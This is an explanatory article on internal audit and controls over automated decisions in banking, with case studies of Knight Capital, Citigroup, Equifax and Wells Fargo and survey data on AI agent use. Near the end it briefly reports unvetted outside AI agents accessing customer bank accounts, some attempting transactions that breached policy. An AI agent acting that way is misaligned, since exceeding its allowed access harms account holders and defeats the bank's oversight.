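# Internal audit and control of fast automated decisions in banking and finance

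## How do banks check their own decisions, and what has automation changed?

Internal control is the set of rules and checks that a bank uses to keep its decisions about loans, payments and trades within limits. Internal audit is a function inside the bank, independent of management, that reports to the board on whether those controls work. Both developed when people made the decisions and a colleague could review their work before it took effect or soon afterwards. Software now makes many of the same decisions in seconds or less, in volumes too large for any team to review. Some of this software follows fixed rules written by programmers, and some uses machine-learning models, which derive their rules from past data. The newest kind is the AI agent, a system, usually built on a language model, that plans steps and acts through software tools.

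### One loan, three lines

Suppose a customer asks a bank for £15,000 to buy a car. A loan officer looks at the customer's income, debts and repayment history, and approves the loan. The officer and their managers own the risk. If the borrower stops paying, their business bears the loss, and part of their job is to run the everyday checks that should prevent such losses.

Loan officers work within limits set by a separate credit risk department, which decides how large a loan one officer may approve alone and how much of a borrower's income the repayments may take up. The department also monitors the results, and asks why if one branch approves far more loans than its neighbours or its borrowers fall behind sooner. A compliance department does similar work for legal duties, such as checking that customers are who they say they are.

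Internal auditors, who neither make loans nor set lending limits, review a batch of loan files some months after the loans are made. They check whether loan officers kept to the limits and whether the risk department noticed when they did not. The auditors report their findings to the board, usually through a committee of directors, so that the executives whose departments they examined cannot set the findings aside without the board knowing.

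The three lines model divides duties among those who run a business (first), those who oversee its risks (second) and internal audit (third). The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, maintains the standard description. The IIA called the model the "three lines of defence" until 2020, when it dropped "of defence" after critics objected that a business succeeds only by taking risks, according to GRC Report's *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* A new version, which appears among the IIA's *Statements of Position*, replaced the earlier position paper on July 8, 2026.

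The updated Three Lines Model keeps the same division of labour. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, management owns and manages risk, specialised risk functions provide expertise and challenge, and internal audit gives independent assurance without taking on management's responsibilities. Assurance here means an opinion on whether something works, given by someone with no stake in the answer. The separation from management matters in practice because an auditor who helped to design a control is in a poor position to judge it. The boundaries are still a little blurred. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, points out that internal audit is the "integrator of assurance" on one page of the new text but later only "may facilitate" the work.

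Two outsiders also check the bank, and people often confuse them with internal audit. The external auditor is an accounting firm that gives an opinion on the bank's annual accounts. It checks whether the bank's car loans as a whole are worth roughly what the balance sheet states, so a single bad £15,000 loan does not affect its opinion. The supervisor is a public authority that examines financial firms and can order a bank to stop a type of lending, whereas internal audit can only recommend it. The supervisor assesses whether the bank lends prudently and could survive its losses, and how good the bank's internal auditors are. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises banks in Britain, and the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area.

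### The tools, and the pace they assume

Banks do most of their everyday checking with methods older than computers. For example, a car loan above the loan officer's limit goes to a second person, who must approve it before the bank releases any money. This works because the buyer can wait a day.

In reconciliation, staff compare two records of the same thing from separate sources, such as the loans in the lending system and the cash that left the bank's accounts, and investigate any difference they cannot explain. Banks often do this overnight, so an error made in the morning can go unnoticed for most of a day. Exception reports list the cases that fall outside set bounds, such as every loan that a manager approved despite the income limit. Somebody then has to read the list, which is manageable when it has thirty lines but not when it has thirty thousand.

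Internal auditors check decisions later still. They might reread 50 of a year's 10,000 loan files, and the rarer a fault is, the more likely they are to miss it. They rank the bank's activities by risk and typically review each one every one to three years, though they adjust their plans in response to events. *Auditing Banks in Uncertain Times* (Wamsley, 2026) quotes Hazem Keshk, the chief internal auditor of a financial institution serving the Middle East and Africa, as saying, "Audit is no longer confined to reviewing the past." That is more an ambition than a description of the method, since a sample of old files covers only past decisions.

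Banks' corporate customers are already relying less on some manual checks. Wamsley cites a survey of 250 senior US finance executives by JPMorgan Chase and Trustpair, in which the share of companies that rely mainly on manual validation fell from 69% to 48% in a year. Trustpair sells fraud-prevention software and benefits from such a finding, but sponsor bias alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop in one year.

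### Checking the software that decides

When software makes decisions that a loan officer used to make, the bank has to check the software too. In banking, a model is a calculation that turns data into a decision or an estimate, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Model risk management is the staged process of listing, testing, approving and monitoring models so that their errors do not cause harm.

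During development, a team chooses data on past loans, fits the model to them and writes down its assumptions. People who did not build the model then validate it, checking that it is sound and fit for its use. They may rebuild parts of it, run it on loans it has never processed, and look for types of borrower for whom it performs badly. After validation, a committee or senior manager approves the model, usually for a stated purpose and with conditions, such as using it only for car loans under £25,000.

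The model then enters live use, where it makes or shapes real decisions, and monitoring begins. Staff watch for drift, a change over time in the model's inputs, outputs or accuracy. If applicants are suddenly much younger or poorer than those in the original data, the model is working under conditions the validators did not test.

In the last stage, validators compare the model's predictions with outcomes. If the model gave each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 100 of them should default. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 10, so chance might plausibly produce 85 defaults or 115, but almost never 180. A recession could produce 180 because it hits many borrowers at once, so the validators would have to work out whether the extra defaults came from a flaw in the model or from the economy.

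The three lines apply here much as they did to the loan officer. The business that uses the model is responsible for its errors, validators normally sit in a risk department, and internal audit examines the whole process, including whether the validators were free to reject the model. But the model's results can't be compared with outcomes until those outcomes are known, which takes a long time for some decisions.

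### Speed, volume and the wait for an answer

Automated decisions vary widely in speed, and trading is at the fast end. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), studied races on the London Stock Exchange in which several firms tried to act on the same price at once, and found that these races most commonly lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).

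Rules set some of the other times. The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 gives banks ten seconds to deliver an instant payment. In the United States, Regulation B gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. US banks also generally have 30 days from first detecting suspicious facts to report them to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. The international Basel capital rules treat a loan as in default once a payment is more than 90 days late.

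Visa processed 233.8 billion transactions in its 2024 fiscal year, or about 640 million a day. Brazil's central bank counted more than 60 billion payments in 2024 on Pix, its instant-payment system, or over 160 million a day. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023, or around 12,600 a day. Practice varies a good deal between firms, and the entries below without a number are rough orders of magnitude.

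| Decision | Typical time to decide | Daily volume | Can the firm undo it? | When the firm learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card authorisation | Around a second | About 640 million (Visa, worldwide) | Often, through a dispute | Weeks to months, when a customer complains |
| Trading order | Microseconds to milliseconds at the fastest firms | Many millions on a large exchange | Yes while it is open, rarely once it has traded | Seconds to days |
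| Instant payment | Seconds; ten at most for the whole payment in the EU | Over 160 million (Pix, Brazil) | Seldom, once the payee has moved the money | Days to months, when a victim reports fraud |
| Consumer credit | Seconds if automated; US lenders have 30 days to answer | Dozens to many thousands at one lender | Yes before payout, hardly afterwards | More than 90 days late for a default, often years |
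| Money-laundering alert | Seconds to raise, days or weeks to review | About 12,600 reports filed (all US firms); alerts are more numerous | A closed alert can reopen, but the money may be gone | Often never |
| Action by an AI agent | Seconds to minutes per step | Varies with the task | A draft, yes; a payment, perhaps not | At once to months later |

Card and instant payments look alike to the customer, but banks have to control them very differently because mistaken instant payments are harder to recover. If a bank wrongly approves a card purchase, it can often get the money back through the card network's dispute process. To recover an instant payment, it needs the recipient's bank to help and the money to still be in the account.

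Credit poses a different problem, because defaults take months to appear. A lender can stop a bad scoring model within minutes of learning about it, but if the first instalment is due a month after the loan is made, even the quickest defaulter takes four months to meet the Basel definition of default. Missed money laundering is even harder to detect. A person usually makes the final decision on an alert, so the pace is manageable, but if the software misses a launderer, nobody complains and the bank may never find out.

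### How much firms let systems decide alone

Automated trading and card authorisation are decades old, but software that takes on open-ended tasks is new. *The Mills Review*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

The newest official count is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA that came out on October 26, 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI of some kind. The questions about agents went only to the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of those, 80% had deployed agents. The same share used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents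 that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. (A firm can appear in several of these groups.)

The 46% probably matters more to anyone designing controls than the 2% that drew the headlines. An agent that acts within preset rules may not need a person's approval for each step, and then the customer's protection depends on the quality of the rules. Neither number measures how many decisions are automatic. The figures exclude conventional fraud models, which block payments automatically but are not agents.

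Firms are most careful about using AI agents where money moves. No more than 9% expected to use them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report of November 13 that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

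The 2% in the 2026 survey can't be compared directly with the 2% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), because the 2026 figure is the share of firms with at least one broadly autonomous agent, while the 2024 figure is the share of AI uses that were fully autonomous. The 2024 survey had 118 respondents and also found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Participation in 2026 was voluntary, as the law firm Burges Salmon noted while the survey was open, so the firms that answered may not be typical.

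Other surveys give higher numbers, in part because "autonomy" has no fixed meaning. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is compatible with the British results only if autonomy includes acting within preset rules, or if the two groups of firms are very different. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52% of industry respondents worldwide were adopting agentic AI, though more than half of those were still running pilots. It put adoption at 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling, again counting pilots.

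*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries, 76% of whom expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. Only 19% had real-time monitoring for drift, and 42% had no defined kill switch, a means of halting a system at once. The survey's sponsors, SAS and Microsoft, worked on it with the research firm FT Longitude, and both sell banks AI products that could fill these gaps. But the British survey also found that monitoring was less common than policy: 94% of full-survey respondents had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, while only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

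Much of this software also comes from outside the bank. DIGIT reports that suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that British firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A validator in that position cannot rebuild the model or inspect its training data, so has to judge it largely by its behaviour. There is also no agreement on who is responsible for the results. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm, compared with only 18% of industry respondents.

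## How much harm can a fault do before anyone stops it?

The harm from a faulty automated decision is the product of four quantities:

**harm = decisions per unit of time × share wrong × average loss per wrong decision × time to stop**

Time to stop is the time from the first wrong decision until the system stops making them. It includes the time people need to notice the fault, decide how to respond and act. A loan officer who approves ten car loans a day and misreads a rule for a working week makes at most 50 bad loans, while a fast trading system can make 50 bad decisions in a fraction of a second.

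### A million payments a day

A hypothetical bank uses a model to check one million instant payments a day for fraud. The model estimates the probability that each payment is fraudulent, then either releases the money or holds it for a closer look. A software update introduces a fault that makes the model release 0.5% of all payments, or 5,000 a day, when it should have held them. At an average loss of £300 each, the fault adds £1.5 million a day to the losses from fraud that the model misses when it works normally.

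| Time to stop | Wrong payments | Loss | How the bank might find the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | About 35 | About £10,400 | An automatic alarm |
| 1 hour | About 210 | £62,500 | An employee spots an odd pattern |
| 1 day | 5,000 | £1.5 million | An overnight check |
| 1 week | 35,000 | £10.5 million | Early complaints from customers |
| 30 days | 150,000 | £45 million | A monthly report |

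The fault is the same in every row. The bank has the most control over how quickly it stops a fault. Customers determine how many payments arrive, and the bank can't know in advance what share of them a future fault will affect. It can reduce the average loss by capping the size of payment that the model may release alone, but then more honest customers have to wait.

Ten minutes is ambitious, because the bank can't wait for victims to report the fraud. But it can count how many payments the model holds. Suppose the model normally holds 1%. In ten minutes it decides about 6,900 payments and holds about 69 of them, with a standard deviation of about 8. The fault halves that number to about 35, which is four standard deviations below normal, so an alarm could detect the drop. Real payments vary more than this, by hour and around payday, so a real alarm would need wider margins. It would also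 miss a fault that released 35 bad payments and held 35 good ones, since the total would still be 69.

The formula assumes that the volume of decisions, the share that are wrong and the average loss stay constant while the fault lasts. In fraud they probably won't, because criminals who find a type of payment that gets through will send more of it.

### Why software errors do not average out

Now suppose 1,000 clerks split the decisions on the same million payments, and each wrongly releases 0.5% of their share. If the clerks err independently, the bank should expect 5,000 wrong payments a day, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.995), or about 71. Almost every day's total will fall between 4,800 and 5,200, so the bank can budget for the loss.

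Software can average the same 5,000 errors a day but, in the extreme case, make none on 199 days out of 200 and get every payment wrong on the other. The standard deviation of its daily errors is then about 70,500, a thousand times the clerks'.

Real systems fall between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between errors on any two payments, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always wrong together), the standard deviation of the number of errors in N payments with error rate p is √(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)). With a correlation of 0.01, it is about 7,050, or a hundred times the clerks', so at this volume even a weak correlation adds far more variation than independent errors do.

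Software errors are correlated because a program treats similar cases the same way. If it misreads a date in one customer's file, it misreads that date in every file with the same layout. Clerks can share an error too, for instance when their manual is wrong, but some will misunderstand the manual and others will question it. A clerk who keeps releasing the same odd payment will probably mention it to someone.

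Identical errors are at least easier to correct. Once engineers know the cause, they can search for every case it affected, whereas a bank has to reread the files to find its clerks' scattered mistakes.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, described what happened in an enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

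The fault was in Knight's order router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges until the whole order is filled. The router still contained a function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

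In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody noticed, and no written procedure required a second person to check.

When trading began, the setting activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Without a working counter, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed another $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost an average of about $115 per trade, or about $10 million a minute.

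Knight had a chance to prevent it. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Senior staff noticed the trouble as soon as the market opened, because a huge position was building up in one of Knight's accounts. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. If the position grew at a steady pace, it passed $2 million in about a second, so a connected limit could have prevented nearly all the loss. The monitoring screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had a control on prices, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening.

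Engineers therefore spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router went on trading. Since the new code was the most recent change, they removed it from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, although staff could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause.

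When Knight's compliance staff reviewed its controls the year before, they listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk had mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. It later paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule that requires brokers to control their access to markets.

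### Citigroup: 14 minutes

Citigroup's failure began with a trader at its London broker who wanted to sell $58 million of European shares on May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain. This account comes from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), in which the regulators fined the firm £27.8 million and £33.9 million respectively.

The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. At about $7,684 a unit, that made a basket worth $444 billion. The screen also showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, which should have revealed the mistake, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price, so the screen displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on.

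| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Fixed limits on single orders blocked | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| The firm actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's controls helped limit the sale to about 0.3% of the basket, but the design of the selling algorithm probably helped at least as much. The algorithm spread each order over the whole day in small slices, so only a little of the basket reached the market in the first few minutes. Even so, the firm lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

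Citigroup's limits included hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could. The system displayed 711 warnings of both kinds in one box, with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader overrode the soft warnings without scrolling through the list. After a smaller incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader had explained that this box appeared frequently. One soft block applied to the basket's total value, but with the price feed down, its warning showed only that the system could not find the value.

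Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since 2013. By the time of the incident, that block was set at $4 billion and would have cancelled the whole order. Another control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far. Citigroup had raised that control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review the change for over two years.

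Selling began at 8:56:40. The trader noticed a problem on a separate risk screen about ten minutes later, at 9:07, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30, after more than three minutes and several attempts. The staff who monitored trading were slower. In the first six seconds, 284 alerts about large orders reached a desk that was covering for absent colleagues. That desk did not escalate them, and spent part of the next few minutes calling other desks and checking newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team, whose system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, emailed the first desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

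Citigroup's internal auditors had found part of the problem 21 months earlier. In August 2020 they reported that nobody monitored whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately, including in the system the trader later used. They warned that erroneous orders might disrupt the market. According to the PRA, the firm fixed a significant majority of the issues its auditors and compliance staff raised between 2018 and 2022, but London still lacked the hard block that mattered most.

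In a less harmful incident in May 2021, an exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. Staff stopped the orders 18 minutes later, after the firm had generated 1,066,493 of them. At that rate, the orders had started about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed. Four months earlier, engineers had switched off a check that duplicated another one, and a software bug had also switched off the control against duplicate orders. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing unusual because the disabled controls sent no alerts.

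### Equifax: three weeks of wrong scores

Anyone watching the market could see that something was wrong at Knight or Citigroup, but a lender that receives a wrong credit score, such as 680 instead of 705, has no reason to question it.

Equifax, a US credit bureau, collects data on people's debts and sells lenders scores based on that data. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), the US consumer finance regulator, found that Equifax put "test code" into live use on March 17, 2022. The code ran on a server that prepared inputs for scoring models, and the server began to calculate date-dependent inputs from a fixed date instead of the current one. The scoring models worked as designed but received these wrong inputs.

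More than 600,000 people received scores that were at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax (2022) reported that fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more. The figures are compatible if Equifax counted scores that rose as well as scores that fell. Equifax says the error ended on April 6, while the CFPB says April 8.

Equifax told Freddie Mac, a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders, that about 12% of the scores it released during the period might be wrong, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Equifax issued wrong credit scores for millions of consumers*. The average loss is much harder to estimate because, as Equifax pointed out, a changed score does not always change a lender's decision. Ten points matter little to a borrower far from any cut-off, but they might mean a refusal or a more expensive loan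 for a borrower near one. An extra quarter of a percentage point on a $300,000 mortgage costs about $750 in the first year. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have received worse terms.

The people affected were also the last to find out. Inman (2022), a property-news site, published Equifax's explanation on May 31, more than seven weeks after the error was fixed. Equifax had notified the lenders and resellers that bought its scores, and its chief executive, Mark Begor, told investors in June that the company had been working with those customers for five or six weeks. But a borrower refused a loan in March could not have known that the score was wrong, and so could not complain.

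Equifax did not say in its statement how it discovered the fault, but it promised that moving to a new computer system would improve monitoring. Scoring the same files with the old and new code and comparing the results would probably have exposed the error before any lender saw a wrong score.

A second coding error in March 2022 shows a limit of the formula. The error duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax corrected the code on April 12 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. The time to stop was a few weeks, but some people's files stayed wrong for months longer.

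### Wells Fargo: an error the bank thought harmless

An error in Wells Fargo's mortgage software lasted about eight years. The bank used the software to assess whether homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages qualified for a modification, such as lower monthly payments, so that they could keep their homes. The software overstated attorneys' fees in its calculation, so some borrowers who should have qualified did not.

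Wells Fargo wrongly denied mortgage modifications to 870 homeowners between March 2010 and April 2018, and about 545 of them lost their homes, according to the bank's November 2018 filing (Fortune, 2018). An earlier filing had put the number of foreclosures at about 400. The CFPB later counted about 3,200 mortgage accounts with incorrect outcomes of some kind, for which the bank was paying about $77.2 million (*In the Matter of Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.*, 2022).

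The bank became aware of the error in late 2013, less than halfway through the eight years. Staff reviewed it, concluded that it did not affect borrowers' chances of a modification, and tried to correct the calculation anyway. In March 2018 the bank discovered that the correction had not worked.

Wells Fargo could have tested its conclusion in 2013 by rerunning its rejected applications with the correct fees and counting how many now passed. Repeating the test after the correction would have shown that the fault remained. Most results probably would not have changed, because a somewhat higher fee affects the outcome only for borrowers close to the threshold. A reviewer who checked a handful of typical cases could easily have found nothing wrong.

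By the formula, this case was nearly the opposite of Knight. The software made about one error a day, while Knight's router made 1,500 trades a second, but each error cost the bank about $24,000 in compensation. That figure understates the harm, because a payment years later does not give a family its home back.

### What carries over to AI

None of these four cases was a failure of AI. Knight ran leftover code, a Citigroup trader typed a number into the wrong field, Equifax's software used the wrong date, and Wells Fargo's formula contained the wrong fee.

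Some lessons from these cases apply to learned models with little change. A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped Citigroup's order whether a trader or an AI agent had filled in the form, because it checks only the size of the order. Learned models also depend on ordinary software to prepare their inputs. A machine-learning model that had passed every validation test would still have produced bad scores if given Equifax's wrong dates.

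An error could spread further when firms share a supplier. One fault at Equifax affected decisions at many lenders, and suppliers provide much of the most important AI at British firms. If several banks use the same fraud model, they may all release the same kind of bad payment on the same day.

Other lessons apply less well to learned models. At Knight and Equifax, the trouble began with a change made on a known day, and engineers could compare the faulty code with a correct version. Drift in a learned model may have no clear starting date, which makes it hard to measure how long the fault ran before someone stopped it. There may also be no faulty line of code to correct, so the bank might have to retrain the model, which could change decisions that were previously right.

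Even a fraud model that is working properly makes mistakes every day, so staff have to detect an increase in errors. At Knight, by contrast, a single unwanted trade was already proof of a fault. AI agents can respond differently to the same input, so their errors may repeat less exactly than those of a conventional program, but a shared weakness can still push thousands of decisions in the same direction.

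In the documented case closest to the invented fraud model, a bank was too cautious. Between 2011 and October 2016, Wells Fargo used an automated system to flag accounts with suspicious deposits for employees to review. The CFPB found in its 2022 order that the bank typically froze all of the customer's accounts, for at least two weeks on average. The freezes affected more than a million customers, and the bank is paying them over $160 million, or about $160 each. The software only flagged accounts, and much of the harm came from the bank's policy of freezing everything when it could have held just the suspicious deposit.

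Records as detailed as the Knight and Citigroup notices are harder to find for newer AI systems. In October 2026, Hale (2026) reported in *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* that agents the banks had not vetted were getting into customers' accounts. According to Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity*, some of the agents tried to make transactions that breached policy. These were outside agents, which are a different problem from a bank's own model making wrong decisions.

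The shortage of detailed cases is weak evidence that such failures are rare. In *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Crosman (2026) describes a Wolters Kluwer study that found most banks unprepared to stop or report a failing AI model. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance software, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. But if the finding is even roughly right, many failures would never reach the public record.

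## Which controls can stop a bad decision in time?

For some errors, a bank can cut the time to stop to zero by blocking an action before it takes effect. Banks usually do this with an automatic limit, a fixed rule outside the model that blocks or holds an action regardless of the model's decision. Other controls act only after an alarm or a complaint, and the slowest only repair the damage. The table lists the controls in the order they would apply to a payment, with examples for the invented fraud model.

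| Control | Example | How soon it acts | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The model can release or hold a payment but not change its amount | Always in force | Wrong releases |
| Input check | The system holds a payment if the customer's history fails to load | Milliseconds | Wrong data that looks normal |
| Size limit | A payment over £10,000 needs a separate check | Milliseconds | Thousands of £300 losses |
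| Rate or exposure limit | A new payee can receive at most five payments an hour | At the sixth payment | Criminals who use many accounts |
| Hold | Staff phone the customer before the money leaves | Seconds to start, hours or days to resolve | A victim who insists that the payment is genuine |
| Automatic suspension | The old model takes over if the new one holds too few payments | About ten minutes | Faults that leave the number of holds unchanged |
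| Kill switch | A manager switches the model off | Minutes, mostly spent deciding | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| Reversal and repair | The bank recalls the money or refunds the victim | Days to months | Money that criminals have moved on |

The most detailed rules for these controls cover trading. In 2010, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the rule that Knight broke. The EU counterpart, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), or RTS 6, also applies in Britain. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, added guidance on February 26, 2026. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) draws on a review that ESMA and national supervisors conducted after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic shares, which Citigroup's mistaken order set off. The review found that most firms had controls on orders,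 but that their practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing is non-binding (ESMA, 2026).

### Permissions and input checks

The simplest way to prevent an action is to make the system unable to take it. Before a firm puts a trading algorithm into live use, RTS 6 requires it to limit how many instruments the algorithm may trade, on how many venues, in what sizes and up to what position. Restricting permissions this way doesn't delay decisions, but it can't prevent misuse of a permission the system needs for its job. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because staff add one when something fails to work and seldom have a reason to remove one.

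Input checks test the data before the model uses it. A check that every price is above zero would have caught the −1 on Citigroup's order screen. Equifax's error was harder to catch this way because its fixed date was a normal date, and only comparing it with the current date would have revealed the problem. A firm also has to decide what happens when a check fails. If the system substitutes a default value and continues, as Citigroup's did, the check may do more harm than good.

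### Limits on size, price, number and exposure

In the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold for the customer or the broker itself. The controls must also reject orders with the wrong price or size, and apparent duplicates. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff explained that a floor broker who takes an order by phone and trades it on paper may check it by hand, but the checks must be automatic once any electronic system helps to execute the order.

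RTS 6 is more specific about the types of limit:

- price collars, which block orders too far from a set price
- maximum values and volumes for a single order
- maximum numbers of messages to an exchange
- throttles, which disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on

These limits catch different errors. A size limit stops one enormous order but not a million small ones, which a message limit or a throttle would stop.

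Trading systems often split a large "parent" order into small "child" orders, and checking only the child orders is not enough. Suppose an algorithm splits an order to buy 1 million shares into 1,000 child orders of 1,000 shares each, and the limit for one order is 5,000 shares. Every child order passes, even if the program gets stuck in a loop, sends 10,000 of them and buys 10 million shares. A check on the running total of the child orders would block the first one beyond the original million, and would have caught the fault at Knight. ESMA expects firms to check this total as well as the parent order and each child order.

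Automated checks on orders take a tiny fraction of a second and need no human attention. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all ten had adequate controls on orders. Many ran them on an internal server that blocked any order breaching a limit. But at some firms it was unclear who owned the controls, and some compliance staff barely understood them. The FCA based its review on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings, so it is better evidence that the controls exist than that they would work in a crisis.

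The American and European rules don't set the size of the limits, because a sensible maximum for a large bank would bankrupt a small broker. SEC staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. ESMA expects firms to use quantitative data and to count how often each control triggers. A limit that has never triggered may be too loose to be useful, and if a limit triggers every hour, it is probably too tight or something upstream keeps producing bad orders.

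No such limit can catch a wrong decision of ordinary size, such as one of Wells Fargo's refusals to modify a mortgage.

### Warnings that people can override

Firms covered by RTS 6 must have hard blocks, which traders cannot override. ESMA strongly recommends, but does not require, soft blocks, which traders may override. Under ESMA's briefing, splitting a blocked order into smaller ones counts as an override, so a firm whose traders can do that does not have a hard block.

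Soft blocks are useful because unusual orders are sometimes correct. But people who see many harmless warnings learn to dismiss them, as happened at Citigroup. ESMA suggests requiring the trader to take an extra step before continuing, such as retyping the order size, and alerting monitoring staff when several soft blocks trigger. Retyping might have helped with Citigroup's order, since the trader had entered the right number in the wrong field.

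RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that a hard block has stopped, for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. An auditor can count these overrides. If a firm makes 40 a week, it is not keeping them to exceptional circumstances, and the limit or the approval process needs attention.

### Holds: ten seconds or four days

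Payments need a different approach because a payment to a criminal usually looks like any other. Holding a payment gives the bank time to find out more, but how long the bank can hold it depends on the law.

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), an instant payment must be completed within ten seconds of the sender's bank receiving the order. If the recipient's bank does not confirm in that time that the money is available, the sender's bank must immediately restore the sender's account. Ten seconds is long enough for software to score the payment, but too short for staff to phone the customer.

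For sanctions checks, banks used to check both parties to every payment against lists of people whose assets the EU had frozen. Most matches were false alarms, such as two people with similar names, but banks could not clear them before the short deadline, so they rejected the payments. The EU therefore told banks to stop screening each instant payment for asset freezes and instead check all their customers at least once a day, and again as soon as new sanctions take effect. This works because whether a person is on a list rarely changes between payments, but it would not work for fraud, where the risk often depends on the particular payment.

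The same regulation has two protections that apply before the ten seconds begin. The sender's bank must compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the customer if they don't match, but this is a soft block because the customer may go ahead. Customers may also set their own maximum for instant payments. They can raise it at any time with immediate effect, so a fraudster who has talked a victim into paying can also talk them into raising the limit.

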